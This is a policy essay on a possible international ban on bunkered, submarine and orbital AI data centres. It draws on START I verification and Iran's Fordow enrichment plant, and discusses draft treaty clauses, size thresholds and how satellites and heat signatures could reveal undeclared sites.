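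Truck-mounted launchers had to be based in restricted areas of no more than five square kilometres, with at most ten launchers in each. They could leave on exercises, but the other side knew where they were based. Several times a year, the other side could choose a base and ask the owner to open the shelter roofs so that satellites could see the launchers. Inspectors made short-notice visits and compared what they found with the reported data.

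Other rules covered equipment that could have supported a hidden stockpile. The University of Oslo's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)* includes a cap on transporter-loaders, the vehicles that carry a missile and load it onto its launcher. The limit is two for each type of single-warhead missile at a deployment area or test range, and six elsewhere. According to FAS, side letters set out how to show that used launch canisters were empty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the parties also banned encrypting the data that missiles transmit during test flights, and any action that would impair the other side's satellites and sensors.

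START I expired in December 2009, and the monitors left Votkinsk. Its successor kept identifiers and inspections but had no permanent factory monitoring, and it expired in February 2026. START I had let each side count the other's mobile missiles without following their movements. States could in principle count AI chips the same way without restricting where they are kept. That approach suits rivals who are content for each other's forces to survive an attack, but supporters of MAIM want AI projects to remain vulnerable.

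### Fordow

Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, near the city of Qom, was secret as well as buried.

On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, France and Britain announced that they had given the agency detailed evidence of a "covert" plant (White House, *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility*, 2009). An American official said that the United States had long known about the site (Michigan Public, 2009). The timing suggests that Iran wrote because it had learned that others had discovered the plant.

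Inspectors visited in late October. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) describes space for about 3,000 centrifuges in 16 cascades, linked groups that enrich uranium in stages. Iran had not yet brought in any centrifuges, but it had installed pipes, cables and mounting pads. It had also put up a utilities building with transformers and water chillers, which a data centre would need too.

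Commercially available satellite pictures showed construction at the site from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006, but it took other intelligence to establish what the plant was for. Several governments gave the agency extensive information about the plant's design, which matched what the inspectors found.

Iran told the IAEA that it chose the location because of threats of attack. It said these threats had led it to prepare "contingency centers" for various organisations, and that in the second half of 2007 it had assigned one to its nuclear agency so that enrichment could continue if its main plant at Natanz were attacked. Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reports that Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, made a similar argument in November 2026, saying that Iran builds underground because its facilities are vulnerable and not for secrecy. The fear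 of attack was well founded, but it does not explain why Iran kept quiet for two years after assigning the site.

The legal dispute was over when Iran had to declare the plant. Under the original reporting rule, a state normally had to give design information 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. Iran planned to start the plant in 2011, so its letter would have been early under that rule. But in 2003 Iran had accepted a stricter version, which required a report as soon as it decided to build. It stopped applying this version in March 2007, a few months before, by its own account, it assigned Fordow to its nuclear agency. The IAEA held that Iran was still bound by the stricter version and had broken its obligations. It also said that the late declaration lowered its confidence that Iran had no other hidden plants.

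President Obama said the plant's "size and configuration" did not fit a peaceful programme. Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* explains that the plant's 3,000 centrifuges were too few to fuel a power reactor but could make highly enriched uranium. The plant was also on a base of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

American officials at first wanted Iran to close Fordow, its enrichment site inside a mountain. The nuclear deal of July 2015 let the site stay open, but Iran agreed to convert it into a research centre and keep enrichment and nuclear material out of it for 15 years, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*. Iran could keep 1,044 of the site's 2,700 or so centrifuges, with 348 for research and work on materials other than uranium and 696 idle, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center. It could enrich uranium only at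 Natanz. Inspectors could enter Fordow to check that Iran was complying.

The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow in November 2019, less than four years after the limits took effect. It could do so quickly because the halls and many of the machines were still there. By 2025 Fordow was Iran's main site for enrichment to 60%. The deal had set a limit of 3.67%, and weapons need roughly 90%.

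On 22 June 2025, American aircraft dropped a dozen bombs of more than 13 tonnes each on Fordow, Iran's underground enrichment plant. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, expected "very significant damage" to the centrifuges, but said that nobody had been able to assess it fully (UN News, 2025). The next day, further strikes hit the access roads and one entrance (IAEA, 2025). A state that bombed a buried data centre would face the same uncertainty and might not know whether to attack again.

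The attack also left most of the inspectors' knowledge out of date. Just before the 2025 war, the IAEA put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kg, of which it had verified 432.9 kg. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), from June, reports that the agency could not give the stock's size or location. Iran had let inspectors into most of its undamaged facilities after the war but into none of the bombed ones. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), written in February, reports that satellite images showed activity at Fordow and Natanz, but that the agency could not tell what it was for.

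The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Grossi told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that the agency had seen no repair or rebuilding at any damaged site since June 2025. In mid-November, Iranian deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi said that inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions were met, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). He suspected that the request for access was meant to find out how well the American weapons had worked. A state with advanced AI whose data centres had been attacked could make the same objection, with some justification.

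Iran's other underground sites have become more worrying in the meantime. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due there on the day the bombing began but have still not seen it, and the agency does not know its exact location, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Satellite pictures of Pickaxe Mountain, a granite peak near Natanz, show more construction in 2026 than in any earlier year, according to Bermudez's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026). The pictures cannot confirm an Israeli claim that Iran has moved centrifuges there, and even the largest American bunker-busting bomb might not destroy the site, according to Gulf News' *Satellite images show surge in construction at Iran’s deeply buried Pickaxe Mountain* (2026).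 The project is several years old and predates the bombing, but Iran has dug faster since.

### What carries over to data centres

The siting rules in these treaties lasted while the parties had little use for the forbidden places. Few companies want to put a large AI data centre in a mountain today, so a siting ban might be easy for states to accept now, as the Seabed Treaty was in 1971. It would be much harder to agree on once a state feared attacks on its data centres, as Iran did for its enrichment plant at Natanz.

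A data centre treaty could copy, almost word for word, the ABM Treaty's promises not to interfere with satellites or hide things from them. These promises would help less, because a data centre's roof always hides its contents from satellites. START's parties could open a shelter to show a launcher to a satellite, but opening a data centre's roof would reveal only rows of cabinets, not what the chips inside were computing.

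A duty to report a site as soon as a state decides to build it is also worth copying, though Fordow shows a weakness in it. Iran said it first prepared the site as a general refuge and only later assigned it to enrichment. A state could likewise dig tunnels for civil defence and decide years later to fill them with chips. If the duty began only with that decision, the state would not have to explain the digging while it was under way, but a duty to report all digging would cover every metro line and mine.

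Inspectors of a data centre would lack some of the evidence that exposed Fordow. They could compare Fordow's size with the needs of a power reactor, but a site with 10,000 H100s could be used either to serve customers or to train a forbidden model. Samples taken at Fordow in January 2023 also contained uranium particles enriched to 83.7%, although Iran had declared enrichment only up to 60%. Computation leaves no such particles, so inspectors would depend on logs and on monitoring equipment installed beforehand.

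Data centres and chips are also harder to monitor because there are so many of them. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, whereas the world has thousands of data centres, nearly all of them ordinary businesses. START allowed each side at most 1,100 warheads on mobile missiles, and a single small cluster contains nine times as many chips. Missiles also have few civilian uses, so a missile in an unreported place is suspicious in itself, while a server in an unreported place is not.

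However, a data centre needs far more electricity than a centrifuge plant. A plant with 3,000 of Iran's early centrifuges probably runs on less than a megawatt, while 10,000 H100s need about 15 MW, not counting cooling. Chips are also harder to put back to work after a move. Iran's missing uranium could be stored indefinitely in a tunnel without power. About ten lorries could carry the servers for 10,000 H100s, which weigh roughly 160 tonnes, but the servers would be useless until they reached another site with enough power and cooling.

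The owner of an existing data centre can upgrade it without changing how it looks from outside. START's negotiators could assign a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. A new type needed test flights that the other side could watch, but a data centre upgrade needs no such test. If the owner of a 15 MW bunker replaced its 10,000 H100s with the chips used at Colossus 2, the same power would support about 17,600 H100-equivalents.

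## What a ban on bunkered and submarine data centres would have to say

Nobody seems to have published a draft treaty that explicitly forbids AI data centres in bunkers or on submarines. The idea appears mainly in arguments about deterrence, such as Hendrycks and Khoja's request that states avoid hardening their projects in alarming ways, and in online discussions of what would happen if a country buried its data centres to defy a ban on advanced AI. Several proposals restrict where AI chips may be kept, but mainly to make inspection easier, and a data centre in a bunker could comply with most of them.

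### Existing proposals on location

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches an agreement under which each state would keep its data-centre chips in factories, data centres, storage sites or facilities that destroy chips, or in transit between them for a limited time. Each chip would have a unique identifier, and the state would report its location to an international organisation. An advantage of listing permitted places rather than forbidden ones is that the drafters do not have to foresee every place where somebody might put a computer. But this list would still permit a data centre at the bottom of a mine, because it permits data centres without restricting where they are built.

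Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, where inspectors might learn secrets that have nothing to do with AI. They also suggest separating AI chips from other computers, since an inspector who checks a site by its power draw learns little if other machines in the same building also use a lot of power. They think states could arrange this separation within one or two years.

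Other proposals, such as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), limit the amount of compute but not its location. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post from 2026, proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of data centres they add. A bunker with 10,000 H100s would use 1.5% of one gigawatt, so a state could respect such a limit and still put its most worrying project in one.

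### The nearest draft

The closest thing to a siting rule comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to enforce the halt. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about 1% of a recent frontier run, would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky summarises the plan as collecting the expensive specialised chips in a limited number of data centres and using them only under international supervision.

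An earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under Article V, each state would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find all its groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents and bring them into facilities that it had declared to a new international agency. Chips would count as one group if they were in the same place, if the links between their machines carried more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they worked together over a network. States could not spread their chips over too many places for the agency to monitor, and the agency could order them to use fewer sites.

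Notes on the If Anyone Builds It website explain the choice of 16. At half of their peak speed, 16 H100s perform about

16 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.

The largest number of chips allowed without declaration would reach 10²² operations in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years, so their owners could do small training runs but would find a forbidden one impractical. Few individuals own that many chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. According to the notes, a site with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and one with 10,000 would probably still be fairly easy. It is unclear how hard a site with 1,000 would be to find, and below 100 the search may become quite difficult.

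Article V also requires that inspectors can physically reach the chips. One suggested test is whether a team could get to any site within 12 hours of leaving an airport with scheduled international flights. A submarine on patrol or a satellite would fail this test. But a bunker near a capital city would pass easily, and Iran's Fordow plant is only a few hours' drive from Tehran's main airport.

MIRI's drafters considered requiring data centres to be far from cities and decided against it. They thought states could probably shut down a data centre without much collateral damage if its owner broke the treaty, and that companies already build many data centres near cities. The first reason holds for a surface site whose power lines an attacker can cut, but it is weaker for chips under a city, because reaching them by force could mean dropping very large bombs on inhabited streets. The drafters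 also noted that other treaties might forbid states to treat AI data centres as military facilities.

The lack of a rule on hardening matters because the draft relies on force as a last resort. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), Article XII recognises a right to conduct narrow cyber and military operations against sites developing superintelligence if other methods fail. The notes on Article V say that gathering chips into declared facilities would also make the chips easier to destroy. Yet a state could declare 10,000 H100s inside a mountain, admit inspectors for years and then expel them. At Patel and Nishball's rate, the chips could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations in under two days, while other states were still working out how to destroy the site. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state breaking out of the agreement might move quickly, and rely on strong verification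 and political will to stop it. A siting ban would give other states a better chance of stopping it by force.

### What counts as a bunker

Depth is the easiest property to measure. A clause might read: "No Party shall operate a covered cluster in any space with more than five metres of soil, rock or concrete above its ceiling." ("Covered cluster" is MIRI's term for a group of chips above the size limit.) Inspectors could check compliance from building plans and a few measurements, and nearly all ordinary basements would remain legal sites.

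A limit on the total thickness of concrete overhead could cover the basement of a 20-storey office tower, because 20 floor slabs of 25 centimetres each add up to five metres. The drafters could count only solid, unbroken cover, but then an owner could get much the same protection from several thick slabs with gaps between them. The drafters would probably have to exempt basements under buildings in ordinary use, which would lead to disputes over what counts as ordinary.

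A depth rule would also miss fortified buildings above ground. domain-b's *Hardened compute* describes companies reusing old bunkers as data centres and others building new sites with reinforced construction. A clause could forbid structures able to withstand more than a set blast pressure, but inspectors could not determine that from satellite images. They would need the structural calculations, which would also help an attacker choose a weapon. The clause could also cover buildings strengthened against earthquakes and tornadoes. A limit on the thickness of walls and roofs would be cruder but easier to check.

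The drafters might instead ban sites "specifically designed" to survive attack, following the Seabed Treaty's wording. That would cover a new bunker but not a disused salt mine, which was designed for extracting salt.

Another approach is to regulate the equipment that a buried cluster depends on. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* points out that disabling the cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. A treaty could allow chips underground if all the cooling plant and transformers stood in the open. Rivals could then shut down the site but not destroy the chips, and the owner could restart it after repairs. Spare chillers stored in the tunnels would shorten the outage, so inspectors would have to look for those too.

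### Ships, submarines and satellites

MIRI's Article V covers chips within each state's jurisdiction. On the high seas a ship normally comes under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies, so an American company's servers on a Liberian-flagged ship would be Liberia's responsibility. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 similarly puts a satellite under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it. A siting ban would therefore need to bind the states that use a cluster as well as the state that registers the vessel or craft carrying it: "No Party shall use, or help others to use, a covered cluster on the seabed or aboard any ship, submarine, aircraft or spacecraft, whoever owns or registers it." The clause should name submarines separately and apply in the owner's own coastal waters, since the Seabed Treaty left gaps on both points.

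A ban on the "use" of chips would still let cargo ships carry unpowered ones to customers. Warships are harder, because navies may want AI chips to process sonar or guide missile defences. A size limit would exempt a ship with a few servers, but 16 H100-equivalents is a low limit for a large modern warship, and no navy would welcome inspectors on board to count its chips. A barge moored in a harbour and powered from the shore is also a hard case. Satellites can see it and inspectors can walk aboard, so the only reason to ban it is that its owner could tow it out to sea.

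Orbital data centres would be easy to find. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs 15 MW, and a solar panel that converts a quarter of the sunlight yields about 340 watts per square metre in orbit, so the cluster would need some 44,000 square metres of panels, or about six football pitches. It would have no rock to shield it, and a state with anti-satellite weapons could destroy it, but inspectors could hardly visit. A treaty meant to keep AI projects vulnerable could allow such a cluster, but one that relied on inspectors checking the chips would have to ban it.

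### The size at which the rule starts

A high limit would let states hide useful clusters underground, while a low one would turn ordinary computer rooms into treaty violations. The following figures use Patel and Nishball's rate of training and 1.5 kilowatts per H100:

| Limit | Power for computing equipment | Time for a run of 10²⁶ operations at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s (MIRI's draft) | 24 kW | about 285 years |
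| 1,000 H100s | 1.5 MW | about 4.6 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 15 MW | about 5.5 months |
| 13,300 H100s | 20 MW | about 4 months |

The 20 MW in the last row is the limit in the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, an American bill that would halt construction of larger AI data centres until Congress sets up a regulatory framework (Oladimeji, 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders unveil AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). That limit suits a bill about electricity and local disruption, but it is too high for a siting ban, because a site just under 20 MW could complete a frontier training run in four months.

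A limit of around 1,000 H100-equivalents seems more workable. It would spare a hospital or a bank with a few AI servers in its basement, and a single site at the limit would need years for a frontier training run. Ten linked sites would need only months, so the clause would have to add up a state's buried chips across all its sites. The limit should be in H100-equivalents rather than megawatts, since newer chips do more computing per megawatt. MIRI's draft has a useful procedure for revising such limits. In an emergency, the head of the agency could change the size limit immediately for thirty days, after which the agency's council would have to approve the change.

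### Military computers

Governments already keep computers in underground command posts, and some of those computers will run AI. A ban without a military exemption would give rivals grounds to demand entry to places from which a state would fight a nuclear war. No nuclear power is likely to allow that. But if the exemption were unlimited, a state could call any buried cluster a command system.

A compromise might read: "Each Party may keep no more than 1,000 H100-equivalents in total at protected command sites that it has listed." But other states could not verify the number without going inside. Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, speculates in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a large military complex under construction near Beijing could hide a data centre campus as well as a hardened command centre. He says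 there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there. Under the compromise, China could list the complex as a command site, and other states would still not know how much computing it held.

### Existing sites, repairs and protection

Companies that already run AI chips in bunkers would need time to move them, and governments would need to agree on which sites were affected. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed by name the warships to be scrapped, and a siting ban could likewise list each existing bunker with a date for emptying it. The notes on the If Anyone Builds It website discuss a staged schedule for bringing chips under monitoring, in which states would declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30 days. However, this would give owners of smaller sites longer to hide their chips.

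The owner of an emptied bunker could put chips back later, much as Iran restarted enrichment at Fordow. A stricter clause would forbid states to keep any protected site "equipped with power and cooling for a covered cluster". That would work for an abandoned mine, but the owner of a commercial bunker full of ordinary web servers needs the same equipment for legal business.

Owners of declared surface sites also have good reasons to protect them. A 2025 report, described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, warned that relatively cheap attacks could disable leading AI data centres for months, and that spies could steal the models inside. A siting ban should not leave such sites open to terrorists and thieves just so that a rival government can also reach them. The clause could allow repairs and any protection against theft, fire and small weapons,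 but forbid new cover over the chips or cooling plant.

The owner of a data centre in the Gulf, where states attacked such sites in 2026, might want concrete walls around its transformers and netting against drones. A ban could reasonably allow walls without a roof, because a satellite could still see the transformer and a large missile could still destroy it. Netting is less clear, because a dense net also hides what is under it. An owner could also use the building work to add space below ground. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing the IAEA's practice of checking a facility's design, to make sure nobody has built hidden rooms for undeclared chips.

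### A ban, a duty to declare and a duty to stay visible

States could instead require every large AI site to be declared, wherever it is, or require declared sites to remain open to view, with no camouflage and with entrances and cooling plant uncovered. The three rules treat the same data centres quite differently:

| Rule | A declared cluster inside a mountain | A secret cluster in a factory | What an accuser must show |
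|---|---|---|---|
| Siting ban | Illegal | Legal | AI chips above the limit in a forbidden place |
| Duty to declare | Legal | Illegal | AI chips above the limit at a site missing from the list |
| Duty to stay visible | Legal if its entrances and cooling plant are in the open | Not covered | Camouflage or new cover at a declared site |

On its own, a ban on data centres in bunkers and on submarines would be a poor way to find secret projects, because a state could hide its chips in a warehouse without breaking the ban. Any serious agreement would start by requiring states to declare their data centres.

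A siting ban would make any buried AI site a violation in itself, so nobody would have to prove what the chips were computing. That is an advantage over an agreement that only limits training, but a duty to declare data centres has most of the same advantage. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, already treat an unauthorised data centre as a separate violation from unauthorised training. Under either rule, an accuser would still have to show that the site contained AI chips, and a locked tunnel entrance with chillers beside it would not prove that.

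A ban on underground AI sites would not shorten the list of suspect sites much either. Suppose satellites find 60 underground sites in a country with enough power and cooling for a data centre. Fifty hold ordinary servers, nine are declared AI sites and one is secret. The declarations clear the nine, leaving 51 to investigate. Banning underground AI sites would close the nine and still leave 51. A ban on all large underground data centres would also close the 50 ordinary ones, and any that remained would be a violation. That would make investigators' work much easier, but it would force out businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

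A siting ban would mostly add a limit on declared sites. It would prevent a state from openly building a protected cluster and then shutting inspectors out. It could also create a violation earlier, if it forbade states to prepare such places as well as use them. If states only had a duty to declare, one caught fitting out a tunnel could say that it had meant to report the site before the chips arrived, much as Iran argued about Fordow. A ban on preparation would remove that excuse and let other states object while the project was still easy to stop.

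These benefits matter most to people who want AI projects to remain vulnerable to attack. A government that only wanted to know where the chips were could accept declared bunkers if inspectors could enter them, and might prefer to use its bargaining power to get that access.

### Where governments stand

No government is publicly backing a siting ban. At their September 2026 summit, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither commitment limits data centres. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two countries to set up a system for notifying each other of incidents, but not to agree on comprehensive rules. VOA also reports that Chris McGuire,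 a former US National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the summit's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

In November, Trump and Xi agreed verbally that humans should be involved in military decisions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this would not affect the two countries' competition for AI supremacy (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). Days earlier, the US government had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres.

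The US moratorium bill would let communities approve or refuse projects, but its published summaries include no rule about underground sites. It would also ban exports of AI chips to countries without similar protections, including China, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, from Sanders's Senate office.

Pressure for broader talks comes from outside the two governments. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called in September for the industry to slow down. The last step of his plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) is for democracies to seek coordination with authoritarian governments while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips, and Beijing called the plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

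NIPP (2026), a paper from an American defence policy institute, opposes arms control for AI on principle. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, unlike a class of weapons that states can count and cap, and that China, being behind, gains by slowing everyone else. A siting ban avoids part of this objection because it doesn't limit anyone's total compute. It would also be an odd way for China to seek an advantage, since China would find it much harder to strike American sites than the United States would to strike Chinese ones.

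The American think tank IFP has a more modest proposal that governments could adopt sooner. It recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. As part of that preparation, the two sides could agree on definitions of a bunker and a covered cluster without committing to a ban.

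## Finding an undeclared data centre above ground

A state could hide AI chips above ground, in a warehouse or an old factory. A ban on data centres in bunkers and on submarines would not apply there, but a duty to declare data centres would. Whether other states could find such a site depends mostly on its size, which depends on how much computing the secret project needs.

### How large a secret project must be

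Suppose that an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about a fifth of its peak speed in the 8-bit format. Patel and Nishball's estimate for a well-built cluster works out at nearly 7 × 10¹⁴, but a hidden site would probably have a poorer network and fewer technicians, so the lower figure seems fairer. With 100,000 chips, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 29 days.

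| H100s | Power for computing equipment | Time for a run of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 MW | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 8 years |

Few governments would wait eight years for a model that might be obsolete by the time it was finished. But a patient government might wait 290 days, especially if an agreement had stopped everybody else's frontier training.

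A secret project would have to run experiments as well as the final training run. If it had to do as many for each run as OpenAI does, it would need more than three years on 10,000 chips. A team that already knew a working recipe, perhaps because its members had built the country's declared models, could skip many of the experiments.

Recent Chinese models suggest how many chips an actual training run needs, and for how long. In November 2026 Unemployment Labs, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, examined the published weights (the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves) of six Chinese models. Developers start training from random values, and traces of those values survive in the finished weights. The pattern depends partly on the type of chip that generated those values, and in all six models it matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, whose export to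 China requires American approval. The group estimated that five of the training runs together needed about 12,000 Blackwell chips (range 7,000 to 22,000), according to Barik, in *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI*. Two of the models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each needed thousands of chips for two to three months, according to the Financial Express article *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*.

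A Blackwell chip is about two and a half times as fast as an H100 in the 8-bit format. The average run would therefore have used about 6,000 H100-equivalents, and a site built for one such run would draw around 7 MW in total. These estimates depend on assumptions about how long the runs lasted and how efficient they were. The traces show only which chips generated the starting values. Unemployment Labs also worked from published weights, which a secret project would not release.

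Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that some of the Claude models Anthropic trained with under 10²⁶ operations had advanced the frontier. If one of them took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, an illustrative figure, 10,000 H100s could repeat the run in about 87 days.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. The post also cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov, another contributor, replied that the statement covers "most" of the models and is consistent with the company's strongest ones having used more. If Claude Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations, he reasons, then training methods that are about three times as efficient would still leave 10²⁶ operations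 for anyone who wanted to match it. So 10²⁶ is a reasonable figure for a hidden project that aims near the top of today's public models, but it is too high for many weaker models that a strict agreement might also want to prevent.

### How the target shrinks

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same level of ability with less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into a single scale to measure progress of this kind and estimated a gain of about sixfold a year. If that continues, the number of H100s needed after t years for work that needs 100,000 today is

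100,000 ÷ 6ᵗ.

That gives about 17,000 chips (25 MW of computing equipment) after one year and 2,800 (4 MW) after two. The number drops below 10,000 after roughly 15 months.

Declared sites are growing over the same period. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Together, the two trends increase the ratio in size between the largest data centre and the smallest one that could repeat a given piece of work about 20-fold a year. Search methods that analysts develop on the largest sites will therefore become steadily less suited to finding the small ones that a cheating state would need.

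How much this matters depends on the agreement. If it lets the leading companies keep training larger models, a hidden site that can only repeat last year's work falls behind them. If it freezes the frontier at some level of ability, a hidden site needs less hardware each year to exceed that level, so a size limit that was adequate when the parties signed will soon be too high.

The sixfold rate may not continue, though. Companies achieved it while spending heavily on experiments, and an agreement that restricted research as well as training would lower it. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend studying how much research bans could lower it. A secret project also benefits only from methods it can invent, read about or steal.

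The last point has shaped Plan A, a proposal under which the United States and China would let only licensed customers have AI chips and would send inspectors to check, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes. In the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, one contributor explains that the plan relies mostly on added compute for progress and heavily limits new algorithms, because a covert project can copy an algorithm but not a stock of chips. The plan would make the remaining algorithmic progress public, on the assumption that every cluster large enough to use it is monitored. backslashN worries that this assumption fails if a good model needs only a modest number of chips.

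Another comment in the same discussion gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project under Plan A, before accounting for the chance of detection. At 1.5 kilowatts each, these would draw more than 2 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear power station. No state could hide them all in one place, and if it split them into sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, it would have to keep 150 sites secret.

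### Training spread over several sites

A developer can train one model on chips spread across several buildings. Each site trains its own copy of the model independently for many steps, and the developer combines the copies only occasionally. Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 398* that researchers at Google DeepMind had made training across several data centres about 100 times more bandwidth-efficient.

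A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupies two terabytes. Two sites exchanging that much every ten seconds would need a link of about 1.6 terabits per second. With a hundred times less traffic, they would need about 16 gigabits per second, and an ordinary company can lease a line of that speed. That is below the 25-gigabit limit in MIRI's draft treaty, so the line alone would not make the two sites count as one group. They would count as one under the draft's other test, whether the chips work together over a network, but inspectors would first have to know that the sites were cooperating.

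With Scher and Thiergart's figure of 5,000 chips per site, a cheat could divide 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of about 7.5 MW each. Every site would be harder to find than a single 150 MW one, but there would be 20 chances to find one. If rivals have a 5% chance of finding any given site, and the chances are independent, the probability that they find at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The chances of finding each site would probably not be independent, because a government with a good disguise would use it everywhere, so a search that missed one site would tend to miss the rest. But finding one site would prove the violation, and its supplies, staff and data links might lead investigators to others.

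Dividing a project among more sites involves more people. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers a network of tens of thousands of small nodes and argues that technicians would have to visit each one, so the owner could never be sure that nobody would report it. Spreading out a project therefore makes it harder to find by satellite but more likely to be exposed by an informant. It also doesn't reduce the number of chips, which other states can try to trace from the factory.

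### Cooling equipment

Cooling equipment is the most useful sign of a data centre in satellite images. Epoch AI looks for it, along with backup generators and substations. All three are outdoors, so other states can look for them without the host's cooperation.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economic only above 5 to 10 MW. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres, roughly the size of a supermarket. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings over 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building looks odd. But the country has almost six million commercial buildings, and more than 100,000 of the smaller ones have a tower of some kind. An analyst would therefore have to notice that the towers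 were too big for the building.

A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on a roof or a concrete pad, much like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with a few ordinary air-conditioning units outside.

Once analysts have found a site, they can learn a lot from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* covers a site in Virginia with 82 MW of computing equipment and 88,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI judged one building to be operating because the fans on its cooling towers left coloured smears in a satellite image. Satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning fan appears in a different position in each colour. Estimates of capacity are rougher, and those based on cooling fans can be wrong by a factor of two, according to TechSpot.

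### Heat

Infrared cameras on satellites can detect warm surfaces at night without the observed state's permission. Wasil and colleagues consider them particularly promising for finding concealed data centres, because a roof or a coat of paint can hide equipment but not the heat it produces.

That heat is difficult to pick out from a distance. HAQAST (2025), a NASA-funded air-quality research team, has been exploring whether Landsat 8, a public satellite, can measure the temperature of data centres. One pixel of Landsat's thermal sensor covers about 100 metres by 100 metres. Averaged over the pixel, a 15 MW site within it releases 1,500 watts of heat per square metre, which is more than the midday sun delivers. A 1.5 MW site releases 150 watts per square metre, which the warmth of an ordinary roof could easily mask. The sensor responds mainly to the surfaces below, but most of the heat from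 either site leaves in warm air or water vapour.

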